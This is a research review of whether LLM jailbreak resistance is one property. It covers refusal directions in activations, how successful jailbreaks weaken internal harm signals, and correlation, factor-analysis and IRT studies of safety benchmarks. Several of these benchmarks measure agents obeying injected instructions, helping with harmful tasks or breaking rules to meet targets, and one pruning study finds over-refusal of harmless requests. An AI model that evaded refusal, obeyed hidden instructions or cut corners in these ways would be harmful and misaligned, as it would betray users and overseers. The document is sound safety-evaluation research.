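The way models control refusal internally could explain why different attacks only partly agree in which models they show to be weak. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, controls refusal. Removing that direction made models stop refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. If every attack worked by weakening this one signal, the same models should tend to be weak against all of them. But in 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that can control refusal. Different attacks could then target different directions, and a model could be well defended on one but not another.

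Recognising harm and refusing to help with it may also be partly separate. Luo and colleagues trained a score on Llama 3.1 8B's internal attention patterns to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. On plain requests it had an AUROC of 0.936. They then tested whether the score could pick out the 27 successful jailbreaks among 100 harmful requests in jailbreak templates. Its AUROC was 0.220, so successful jailbreaks usually scored as less harmful than failed ones.

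This score applies to prompts, so it isn't evidence of how safety scores rank models. It does suggest that many successful jailbreaks weaken the signals a model uses to detect harm. But for Mistral, the score was no better than chance at predicting which prompts would succeed. Automated graders labelled which prompts succeeded, and their agreement was only about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

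Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, studied what happens after an attack gets past refusal. They set to zero the parameters that most supported harmful answers, except those that mattered for ordinary tasks. Removing at most about 0.001% of a model's parameters in this way sharply reduced harmful answers under a range of jailbreaks, with limited damage to other abilities. Removing parameters chosen using one kind of harm, such as malware, also reduced other kinds, such as hate speech.

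A developer could therefore make a model more resistant to many attacks by changing one small part of it. That makes a common cause of resistance possible, but it doesn't mean existing models differ mainly in this part. The parameters help produce harmful answers, and two models that produce them in the same way could still differ in which disguises get past their refusals. The pruned models also refused some harmless requests, including questions about personal finance, so part of the improvement came from greater caution.

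Luo and colleagues also looked for a sign of success that different disguises have in common. They trained a second score directly on which jailbreaks had worked, and it reached an AUROC of 0.875 on a type of template left out of its training. A score of this kind reached only 0.725 on jailbreaks from a more varied collection. They cite an earlier study in which similar predictors, trained on one family of attacks and tested on another, sometimes did worse than chance. Templates thus seem to get past refusal in the same way, at least in Llama, but other kinds of attack may work differently.

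## Do safety benchmarks rank models in the same order?

Xu and colleagues found only moderate agreement between 13 attacks on which models were weak, even though the attacks all used the same harmful requests. Safety benchmarks usually also differ in their requests, graders and settings, and many test quite different behaviours under the name of safety. Two research teams have checked whether such benchmarks rank the same models in the same order.

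### Four agent benchmarks and Kendall's W

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on four benchmarks for agents. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent carries out for a user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure how often an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, which is called prompt injection. ODCV-Bench gives an agent a performance target and measures how often the agent breaks ethical or legal rules to reach it. A higher score means the model is less safe.

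| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6% | 55% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10% | 50% | 0% | 39% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 12% | 89% | 0% | 35% |
| GLM-5.1 | 12% | 97% | 0% | 25% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 16% | 76% | 0% | 36% |
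| Kimi K2.5 | 20% | 97% | 0% | 30% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok 4.20 scores worst on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but best on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 scores best on ODCV-Bench but ties for worst on AgentDojo.

To measure agreement among all four rankings at once, Li and colleagues used Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It starts by adding up each model's ranks. If the tests agree, the safest model collects only low ranks and the least safe only high ones, so the totals lie far apart. If the tests disagree, high and low ranks cancel out and the totals bunch together. For m tests and n models without ties,

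$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

where S is the sum of the squared differences between the models' totals and the average total.

Llama 4 Maverick couldn't complete AgentHarm because of limits on access to the model, so the calculation covers the other 11. Four identical rankings of 11 models would give S = 1,760 and W = 1. Li and colleagues report W = 0.10, which is below the average for unrelated rankings (1/m, or 0.25 for four tests). Their p-value of 0.94 means that unrelated rankings would produce a W at least this high 94% of the time.

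The exact value of W is uncertain. Calculated from the rounded scores above, with tied models given the average of their ranks, W is 0.15 (S = 267), or 0.19 after the usual correction for ties (p about 0.67). The published value of 0.10 may reflect a different treatment of ties. None of these values is evidence that the four rankings agree.

This result depends heavily on AgentDojo, whose scores look odd. Three of the strongest models have a 100% attack success rate (ASR) there, yet none of them failed any of the 50 cases in InjecAgent, the other injection test. Li and colleagues argue that the 100% scores are real because four of AgentDojo's five simulated workplaces rank the models similarly. But a scoring fault common to all the workplaces would produce the same consistency. Reversing the AgentDojo ranking as a sensitivity check raises W from 0.19 to about 0.56, with p about 0.01. This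 is not evidence that the scores are wrong, but someone should read the transcripts before anyone relies on the finding.

### Three benchmarks on the same 18 models

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues ran a similar comparison on older models, released in 2024 and 2025. They used AgentHarm, InjecAgent and R-Judge. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and judges whether each was unsafe. The comparison uses the model's specificity on R-Judge, which is the share of harmless records it correctly judged harmless.

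These five models show how much the order changes. Rank 1 is the safest of 18.

| Model | AgentHarm | InjecAgent | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 17 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2 | 11 | 15 |
| o3-mini | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 13 | 1 | 6 |
| Mistral Nemo | 15 | 16 | 5 |

Across the 18 models, the rank correlations calculated from the published scores are about +0.39 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, +0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, and -0.22 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. Wang and colleagues report a median correlation of 0.22 between benchmarks, which is apparently the median of the absolute values. With the signs kept, the median is 0.02.

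A shortage of test items can't explain the disagreement. When Wang and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's items in half, the two halves ranked the models almost identically. After they adjusted for the halves being shorter than the full test, consistency was at least 0.96 for all three benchmarks. Correcting for so little noise would barely change the correlations. However, each model was run only once on each benchmark, so this check doesn't measure how much results vary between complete runs.

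### Misuse, injection and judgement

None of this counts against jailbreak resistance as a single property, because the benchmarks test different things. In AgentHarm, the user is the attacker, and a safe model refuses to help. In an injection test, a third party attacks the user through a hidden instruction. That instruction may look harmless to the model, such as a routine request to forward a file, so the model has to recognise that it didn't come from the user. R-Judge and ODCV-Bench have no attacker. In R-Judge, the model only judges what another agent did, while ODCV-Bench tests whether the model cuts corners under pressure to succeed.

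A model could easily be good at one of these and bad at another. For example, it might refuse every request for malware but obey an instruction hidden in an email. Campbell and Fiske require high correlations only between tests of the same trait. Wang and colleagues likewise say that disagreement between their benchmarks doesn't make any of them invalid. But the results are evidence against using any one of these scores as a measure of a model's safety in general.

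Combining scores from several safety tests doesn't make the rankings agree. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compares a combined score from nine existing safety tests with a new test that generates fresh attack prompts. The rank correlation between the two is -0.04, and a model's position differs by about seven places on average. The combined score includes content-moderation tests, and models that refused nearly all the attacks did badly on these. Qwen 3.5 models, for example, resisted 98% to 99% of the attacks but scored about 42% on one moderation test. In the combined score, a model's strong results on one test therefore offset its weak results on another.

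### Two tests of harmful compliance

Wang and colleagues also gave their models a jailbreak test of 50 StrongREJECT prompts, each placed in three published templates. Like AgentHarm, the test measures whether a model helps a user do harm, but it evaluates text responses rather than actions taken with tools.

To keep general knowledge from creating a correlation, they first removed the part of each ranking that the models' scores on two knowledge tests could predict, then correlated what was left. The intervals come from resampling developers, as explained below.

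| Benchmark | Models | Correlation with the jailbreak test | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 19 | +0.72 | +0.17 to +0.97 |
| InjecAgent | 21 | +0.21 | -0.36 to +0.67 |
| R-Judge | 20 | -0.11 | -0.73 to +0.56 |

We would expect this pattern if harmful compliance is a fairly coherent property and the other two benchmarks measure something else. The intervals overlap a lot, so the difference between the rows is much less certain than it looks from the three correlations alone.

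AgentHarm and the jailbreak test probably don't agree mainly because OpenAI models graded both. A Gemini grader ranked the models on the jailbreak test almost exactly as the original grader had, with a correlation of 0.98. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which could make an incompetent agent look well behaved. When Wang and colleagues replaced its score with a refusal rate, again graded by Gemini, the correlation between the two tests fell only to +0.67.

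A bigger worry is that two models with jailbreak scores have no usable AgentHarm result. Whatever their AgentHarm scores, the correlation would stay between +0.46 and +0.78. But if both had scored 0.90 out of 1 for safety, the interval would include zero, running from -0.22 to +0.90.

The choice of templates also affected the correlation. Wang and colleagues first used a single role-play template, and 11 of 22 models refused every request. The correlation with AgentHarm was then only +0.50, because the test couldn't rank those 11 against each other. When they averaged over three templates, no model had a perfect score. All three templates are fixed and public, so the +0.72 correlation is only weak evidence about how models rank under adaptive attacks or in long conversations.

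### The same label

Benchmarks with the same label don't always agree as well as these two. Desai and colleagues ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models. They dropped eight whose rankings they couldn't trust, including four on which the best model scored hardly better than the median model. Their "refusal" group includes HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, the toxic requests from OR-Bench and the jailbreak part of SG-Bench. Rank correlations within the group varied widely and were often close to zero or negative. Benchmarks of reasoning or knowledge agreed much more consistently.

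The "refusal" label covers tests in different formats. One is multiple-choice, and it ranks the models more like other multiple-choice tests do than like refusal tests with written answers. Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted a high correlation between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared label did. When Desai and colleagues reduced the scoring formats to two categories, graded by a language model or not, a shared label no longer predicted the correlation.

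That last result is hard to interpret because only the refusal benchmarks in this comparison had language-model graders. The apparent effect of the grading format may therefore come from something else the refusal tests have in common. Desai and colleagues also warn that weak correlations don't necessarily mean the tests are bad, since a broad safety label can cover several distinct properties.

Even one benchmark can produce several rankings from the same responses. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) tested 26 small models (at most 4 billion parameters). Its grader gave 1 for a safe response, 0 for a harmful one and 0.5 for anything unclear, such as irrelevant or garbled text. On HarmBench, 55% of the responses from 16 of the models were unclear. The average model's rank varied across a range of 7.4 places depending on whether these responses were counted as safe, harmful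 or something in between, or were left out. On a simpler test with only 6% unclear responses, the range was 0.75 places. Two benchmarks are unlikely to agree on the order of such weak models when each benchmark's ranking depends on how it scores unclear responses.

Comparing the text of benchmark prompts can't show whether the benchmarks rank models in the same order. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) used numerical representations of meaning to sort the prompts of five safety datasets into six clusters, such as privacy and self-harm. The datasets covered the clusters unevenly, and two had much longer prompts, with medians above 700 characters compared with 55 to 136 for the rest. The study includes no model scores. In statistics, "orthogonal" often means uncorrelated, but here it refers to differences in meaning between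 prompts.

Tests with similar prompts don't always rank models more alike than tests with different prompts. The 13 attacks on shared HarmBench requests produced different rankings, while AgentHarm's tool tasks and the StrongREJECT questions produced similar ones.

### What a small panel can establish

Nearly all these correlations come from only 10 to 20 models, so they can change substantially as more models are added. In Wang and colleagues' data, R-Judge and AgentHarm correlated at -0.64 across the first seven models, as if models that judged harmless records well were worse at refusing harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

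A standard method for putting an interval around a correlation r first converts it to a scale on which sampling error is roughly normal:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.60 across 12 models. Then Fisher's z is 0.693 and its standard error is 1/√9, or 0.333. The 95% interval for z is 0.693 ± 1.96 × 0.333, or 0.040 to 1.346. Converting back gives correlations from 0.04 to 0.87, so the two benchmarks might be almost unrelated or nearly interchangeable.

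The interval for the same correlation narrows slowly as the panel grows:

| Models | 95% interval for r = 0.60 |
|---|---|
| 7 | -0.28 to 0.93 |
| 12 | 0.04 to 0.87 |
| 18 | 0.18 to 0.83 |
| 53 | 0.39 to 0.75 |
| 160 | 0.49 to 0.69 |

For rank correlations, these intervals are approximate and slightly too narrow. The same method gives an interval from -0.94 to +0.22 for the correlation of -0.64 from seven models, so that correlation was not good evidence of a trade-off. Wang and colleagues also drew random sets of seven from their 18 models. A quarter of the sets gave a correlation of 0.5 or higher, or -0.5 or lower, which is about as often as two unrelated tests would.

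A low correlation across a small panel of models is equally weak evidence that two tests don't agree. For example, a correlation of 0.02 across 18 models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about -0.45 to +0.48.

All these intervals assume that the models are independent, but models from the same developer often share training data and safety training, and are sometimes built from the same earlier model. The 18 models come from only eight developers, and six of the models are OpenAI's. Leaving out Meta's three models raises the correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm from +0.02 to +0.39, and leaving out another developer's models lowers it to -0.22.

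Suppose 18 models come from six developers, three from each, and the developer accounts for 70% of the variance in scores on both tests. If the tests are unrelated, their correlation will vary by chance about as much as it would among nine independent models. The 70% figure is hypothetical but plausible, since among 33 models from seven developers, the developer accounted for more than half of the variation in jailbreak rank that knowledge scores did not explain.

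Resampling developers takes this into account by treating the panel as eight groups rather than 19 separate pieces of evidence. Each round draws eight developers at random, allowing repeats, includes all the models of each developer drawn, and recalculates the correlation. This produced the wide interval of +0.17 to +0.97 for AgentHarm and the jailbreak test.

We also learn little from a panel if its scores bunch together at one end of the scale. In Li and colleagues' comparison, ten of the 11 complete models scored 0% on InjecAgent, and Grok 4.20 ranked last because it failed one case in 50. Li and colleagues had already chosen the harder of two versions of the benchmark because most models scored near zero on the easier one. InjecAgent's success rates ranged from 6% to 69% on the older models that Wang and colleagues tested, so a benchmark that once separated models well may not separate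 newer ones.

Scores were also bunched on AgentHarm, though less than on InjecAgent. Ten of the 11 models scored between 4% and 20% on only 50 tasks, and most of their intervals overlap. Bunching on InjecAgent doesn't by itself explain the low W, because W for the other three benchmarks is still about 0.19, below the 0.33 that three unrelated rankings would give on average.

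## How many factors do analyses of safety scores find?

Eight benchmarks have 28 pairwise correlations, too many to judge one at a time. Factor analysis looks for a few unobserved variables, called factors, that could account for all of them. If jailbreak tests measured one property and little else, a single factor should be enough. A single factor is nearly enough for capability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor behind ten capability benchmarks, and this factor explains 75% of the variance in scores across 156 models.

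### How factor analysis works

Suppose we rescale the scores so that every test has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With a single factor, the score of model m on test i is

$$z_{mi} = \lambda_i f_m + u_{mi}$$

Here f is the model's standing on the factor, λ (the loading) is how strongly the test reflects that factor, and u is whatever is specific to the test, including noise. If the u terms are unrelated across tests, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would correlate at 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Squaring a loading gives the share of the test's variance that the factor explains, here 81%, 64% and 49%, or 65% on average.

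In practice, the software works backwards from the correlations to find the loadings that best reproduce them. Suppose two more tests have loadings of 0.5 each but correlate with each other at 0.70. A single factor predicts a correlation of only 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5), so the two tests must share something that the other three lack, and a second factor can account for it. What they share might be a property of the models or a grader that both tests use, and the arithmetic is the same either way.

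Researchers often decide how many factors to keep by looking at eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the amount of variance one component accounts for, in units of one test's variance. If k tests all correlate with each other at r, the first eigenvalue is 1 + (k - 1)r and each of the others is 1 - r. For eight tests that correlate at 0.50, the first eigenvalue is 4.5, or 56% of the total variance.

Chance alone makes the first eigenvalue larger than the rest, especially in small datasets. Horn's parallel analysis accounts for this by generating random datasets with the same numbers of models and tests, and keeping a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than nearly all the random eigenvalues of the same rank.

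*Safety, or Just Capability?* analyzes five scores for 18 models, taken from R-Judge, InjecAgent, AgentHarm and two knowledge tests. The first principal component explained 48.7% of the variance, only slightly more than the cut-off from parallel analysis, which compares the results with those from random numbers. With so little data, that cut-off was an eigenvalue of 2.18, or about 44% of the variance. When the researchers used ranks instead of raw scores, the first component's share fell to 40.8%, and parallel analysis retained no factor. Leaving out Meta's three models reversed the direction of AgentHarm's loading. A panel this small can neither establish a common factor nor rule one out.

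### The two-parameter IRT model

The largest factor analysis of safety scores first turns each model's answers into one number per benchmark. It does this with the two-parameter version of item response theory (IRT):

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

The model's standing is θ. The item's difficulty, b, is the value of θ at which a model passes half the time. The item's discrimination, a, sets how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. On a harmful request, passing normally means refusing.

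If an item has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 2, the exponent for a model with a standing of 1 is 2 × (1 - 0.5) = 1, so the model passes with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. A model with a standing of 0 passes the same item 27% of the time. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the probabilities would be 56% and 44%, and the item would provide little evidence of which model is stricter.

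The software estimates each model's θ and each item's difficulty (b) and discrimination (a) from a table of passes and failures. Using one θ per model assumes that resistance to jailbreaking is a single property, which is what we want to find out. A multidimensional version gives each model several θs and each item a separate discrimination for each θ, so researchers can check whether the extra dimensions improve predictions.

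Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted a one-dimensional item response theory (IRT) model separately to six benchmarks, including HarmBench. The estimated standings correlated with raw safety scores at 0.97 or higher, and predicted pass rates for each item were close to the actual rates. They conclude that IRT's assumptions look reasonable for these benchmarks.

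This is weak evidence for a single trait, though. The standings and the raw scores come from the same answers, so they would agree closely even if the benchmark mixed two traits. Each item's average pass rate is also easy to match, because every item has its own difficulty. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that safety may not be one trait, since a model could resist direct harmful requests yet be vulnerable to prompt injection. They aimed to shorten the benchmarks, and one dimension may be enough for that.

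### Eight benchmarks and 134 models

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (August 2026) tested the assumption across eight benchmarks, which they ran on up to 192 models with 1 billion to about 1 trillion parameters. They collected one answer to each request, with randomness switched off. Their factor analysis uses the 134 models with a valid grade on every item of every benchmark.

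One factor explains 47% of the variance in the models' standings, two explain 69%, and three explain 77%. It takes three factors to explain about as much variance in safety scores as one explains in capability scores.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues prefer three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. This table lists each benchmark's main factor and grader.

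| Benchmark | What it tests | Grader | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing restyled harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | Language model | Refusal strictness (reversed) |
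| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Harm that depends on context | String matching | Contextual harm |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| TruthfulQA | Giving truthful answers | Text-similarity score | Truthfulness |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two separately built tests, correlate at 0.89. Both have negative correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, between -0.67 and -0.77, so models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. This matters for whether resistance is distinct from readiness to refuse. The refusal and contextual-harm factors correlate at 0.65, while refusal and truthfulness are almost unrelated, at 0.01.

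### Two factors or three?

Whether there are two factors or three depends on the criterion. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better a factor model reproduces the correlations among the tests than a model that treats them all as unrelated. By convention, a value above 0.95 is acceptable. The CFI is 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the remaining misfit and should be below 0.06. It is 0.32 with one factor and falls with each added factor, but it never gets below 0.06. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe this as a known problem when there are few tests.

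Parallel analysis finds two or three factors, depending on the version used. The version that matches the researchers' method of factor analysis keeps three. The version based on principal components keeps two, but the researchers note that it tends to find too few.

They also fitted the multidimensional IRT model directly to 5,055 items, without first reducing each benchmark to one number. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises every added parameter, favours two dimensions. A third dimension improves the fit by about 22,600 points on the BIC's scale, but the penalty for its roughly 5,000 extra parameters is slightly larger, at about 24,750. The third and fourth dimensions still improve predictions for models left out of the fitting. The second dimension raises the log-likelihood of those predictions by 14,718, the third by 6,794 and the fourth by only 2,286.

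None of these criteria favours one factor. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues firmly conclude that there are at least two, but say they can't cleanly decide between two and three. They also say that the factor names summarise which tests group together and aren't necessarily validated constructs.

### Reversing OR-Bench-Hard

A model that refuses more scores higher on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench but lower on OR-Bench-Hard, so a simple average of the three combines gains and losses from the same behavior. The mean of the three correlations is -0.18.

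Reversing OR-Bench-Hard, so that a high score means refusing more harmless requests, changes the signs of two correlations. All three tests then correlate positively, and the mean correlation rises to 0.78. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how well 25 well-chosen items could reproduce the ranking of new models on the full three-test average. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.79 before the reversal and 0.96 after it. For the average of all eight benchmarks, using 25 random items, it rose from 0.65 to 0.82.

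The reversal makes the average a coherent measure of strictness, but not a good measure of safety, because a model now scores higher for refusing harmless requests. Factor analysis can't determine how much weight to give caution and helpfulness, so anyone who wants to reward both has to choose the weights themselves.

### Factors that follow the graders

The factors don't match the content of the benchmarks very well. AdvBench pairs with a test about health, and Do-Not-Answer with a test of truthfulness, even though both consist of harmful requests, mostly in plain words, and so seem to belong with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench.

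The factors correspond much more closely to how the benchmarks are graded. A language model grades every benchmark on the refusal factor. Both benchmarks on the contextual-harm factor use string matching, and the two on the truthfulness factor use other automatic scorers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues don't draw this comparison, but it can be seen in their list of benchmarks.

Graders could create factors. If a model refuses in unusual words, two different lists of refusal phrases may both miss its refusals, giving it low scores on both tests, though a language model would recognise the refusals. Even the negative correlations with OR-Bench-Hard could partly arise from grading. If a grader tends to misclassify one model's cautious answers as refusals, it raises that model's score on HarmBench and lowers it on OR-Bench-Hard.

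There are 210 ways to divide eight benchmarks into a group of four and two pairs, but the 1-in-210 chance of an exact match overstates the evidence against coincidence. One of the pairs groups the classifier with the text-similarity score. These have little in common, and nobody would have an obvious reason to group them without having seen the factors. The pairing of the two string-matched benchmarks is less open to that objection, and it would happen by chance one time in 14.

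There is also evidence that the graders don't fully explain these factors. The four benchmarks on the refusal factor share content as well as a type of grader, and they don't all use the same grader. The refusal and contextual-harm factors correlate at 0.65 even though their tests use quite different graders, which suggests that a real difference between models affects both.

So the pattern fits method variance but doesn't prove it. A direct test would be to regrade all the responses to the harmful requests with one language model and one set of instructions, then repeat the factor analysis. If AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer moved onto the refusal factor, differences between the graders had probably kept them off it. Otherwise, the cause would be the requests or the models. The researchers have released the responses, so the test wouldn't require running the 192 models again.

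Even a clear result would bear only indirectly on jailbreaks, because most of the suite consists of plain requests. The closest test to a jailbreak is the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark (AHB), which rewrites harmful requests in other styles. Its place alongside HarmBench and SORRY-Bench is mild evidence that models that refuse plain requests also resist restyled ones, though the benchmarks' similar graders weaken this evidence. The suite doesn't include automated searches, long conversations or repeated sampling.

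### One dominant dimension in MultiJail

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, May 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers tested 61 model configurations on MultiJail, a set of 315 requests, each in ten languages. They collected ten responses to each version of each request, about 1.9 million in all, and graded them with GPT-5.2. The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, far above the ratio of 3 they required before treating the data as one-dimensional. They conclude that safety is mainly one dimension, and that models refuse different kinds of harm through a shared mechanism.

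They also cite a Kaiser–Meyer–Olkin value of 0.942, which is very high. But that statistic measures whether the variables have enough in common for factor analysis to be worthwhile, and data with two or three strong factors can produce an equally high value.

The eigenvalue ratio is better evidence, at least about harmful topics. MultiJail covers 18 of them, from theft to self-harm. If models had learned a separate defence for each topic, results on requests about the same topic should still be correlated after accounting for each model's overall resistance. The average remaining correlation is only 0.027 within topics, compared with 0.004 between them.

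The result is much weaker evidence about kinds of attack, because the format hardly varies. Despite the benchmark's name, its published examples are mostly direct questions, and the only disguise they use is translation. The same grader also scored every response. Items that share a format and a grader would look one-dimensional whether their scores reflect the model or the testing procedure.

In the invented breakdown of variance from earlier, two tests with the same attack and grader correlated at 0.85, although only 40% of the variance came from the model. Items within one benchmark also share an attack and a grader, and a factor analysis can separate the variance due to the model from the rest only if the attack and the grader vary.

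The uniform format is probably a bigger concern than grading errors, since GPT-5.2's grades agreed with those of two human evaluators on 93% and 97% of a sample of 300 responses.

The prompts in MultiJail do vary in language, and the effect of language depends on the model. Across the 16 Grok configurations, attacks succeeded 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali, whereas GPT models were often weakest in Swahili or Javanese. Zhang and colleagues therefore add an adjustment for each language to each model's general standing. So safety scores can have one dominant dimension and still include interactions that change which model looks safer.

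They repeated the analysis on another multilingual benchmark, XSafety, and found a ratio of only 3.31, which they call borderline. XSafety is more varied, with categories such as goal hijacking, so format may explain some of the difference. They also collected only one response per request on XSafety, which adds noise and weakens the first component. In their simulations of data with one true factor, the first component explained 24% of the variance with one response per request and 73% with ten.

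### HarmBench on its own

Safety scores may reflect more than one property even when every response is graded the same way. In October 2026, Stewart, Botter and colleagues, in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analysed the HarmBench results of 81 models from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. The same two language models had graded every response. Of the four datasets on the leaderboard that might measure refusal of harmful requests, only HarmBench still separated the models. Average pass rates on the other three were between 92% and 94%.

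HarmBench contains 199 standard items (direct requests), 99 contextual items (requests placed in a longer scenario) and 100 items that ask for copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues compared IRT models by hiding a fifth of the results and predicting them from the rest. They scored the predictions by log-loss, which is lower when an IRT model gives a higher probability to what happened. The last column converts log-loss into a typical probability, the geometric mean.

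| IRT model | Items | Log-loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best one-dimensional model | All | 0.322 | 72% |
| Standard, contextual and copyright separate | All | 0.258 | 77% |
| One dimension | Without copyright | 0.293 | 75% |
| Standard and contextual separate | Without copyright | 0.278 | 76% |

Stewart and colleagues also report a far worse log-loss of 0.470 for the one-dimensional, two-parameter model on all the items, probably because the fit failed. The simpler model in which all items discriminate equally fitted the training data much better. Since it is a special case of the two-parameter model, this couldn't have happened if the software had found the best two-parameter solution. The fair comparison is with 0.322, and the three-dimensional model beat that in all five random splits of the data.

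Copyright accounts for much of the separation. The copyright factor correlates with the standard one at only 0.45, while the standard and contextual factors correlate at 0.79. The likely reason is that reproducing a protected text depends on whether the model memorised it, as well as whether it refuses the request. Without the copyright items, a second dimension still improved predictions in every split, but only from about 75% to 76%. As Stewart and colleagues say, this isn't enough to establish two distinct constructs.

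The researchers also tested whether models with the same overall standing do equally well on each item, whoever built them. When they don't, psychologists call it differential item functioning. OpenAI and Anthropic models with similar standings differed on 13 of the 398 items. When the researchers matched the models separately on standard, contextual and copyright items, only one difference remained. This matching may hide real differences between developers, because the separate standings are calculated from the same items. With just 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models, small differences would also be easy to miss.

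The HarmBench result is mixed evidence on whether jailbreak resistance is a single property. Differences in grading don't explain why the copyright items are separate from the rest, so content does create separate dimensions. But among the items that ask for help with something dangerous, refusal is close to a single dimension, much as it is in MultiJail. Both findings concern requests that come with, at most, a longer scenario.

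### Panels that mix guarded and unguarded models

The choice of models can also create a strong first factor. Suppose a quarter of the models in a panel have almost no safety training and the rest have plenty, and scores on eight tests are uncorrelated within each group. The models with almost no safety training still score worse on every test, so the tests correlate across the whole panel.

If p is the share of unguarded models and d is the gap between the groups, measured in standard deviations within a group, the correlation between any two tests is

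$$r = \frac{p(1-p)d^2}{1+p(1-p)d^2}$$

If a quarter of the models are in one group (p = 0.25) and the group means differ by two within-group standard deviations on every test (d = 2), the correlation r between any two tests is 0.43. With eight tests, the first eigenvalue is 1 + 7 × 0.43, or 4.0, and the others are each 0.57. The first component accounts for half the variance and is seven times as large as the next, even though a model's score on one test doesn't predict its rank within its group on another.

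This is partly true of MultiJail's panel. Success rates for its 16 Grok configurations run from 5.3% to 28.1%, while no other configuration exceeds 11.8%. The panel's 61 configurations also come from only 16 base models, each run at up to four sampling settings. Refitting the IRT model to the 16 base models alone gave almost the same ranking, so the extra configurations did little to distort it, but they also added little independent evidence about the number of dimensions. Repeating the eigenvalue check without Grok would show how much of the 7.37 depends on one developer's models.

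A first factor of this kind reflects a real difference. The unguarded models are easier to misuse, and a test that detects them is useful. But the tests may still disagree about the models a careful buyer would choose between.

The eight-benchmark study tested models ranging from very small open ones to commercial ones. By the same reasoning, that range should strengthen the first factor, yet a single factor still fitted badly, which makes the evidence against a single factor stronger. HarmBench's panel is also mixed, with average pass rates of 78% for closed models and 51% for open ones.

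None of these studies analysed several kinds of jailbreak with one grader on a large set of models. The closest data are Xu and colleagues' results for 13 attacks on ten models. If every pair of attacks correlated at the average of 0.49, the first component would explain 53% of the variance. Among the seven models with the highest attack success rates, where the average correlation was 0.12, it would explain only 19%. Ten models are far too few for a factor analysis, but the drop suggests that a factor found on a mixed set of models should be checked separately on the well-guarded and poorly guarded ones.

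## Is jailbreak resistance distinct from capability and from readiness to refuse?

A single strong factor behind jailbreak scores could be general capability or readiness to refuse rather than resistance. A more capable model may recognise more disguised requests, though it may also write more useful answers when it complies. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero. To meet Campbell and Fiske's discriminant requirement for measuring a distinct property, jailbreak tests should agree more closely with one another than with tests of capability or readiness to refuse.

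### What a strong common factor looks like

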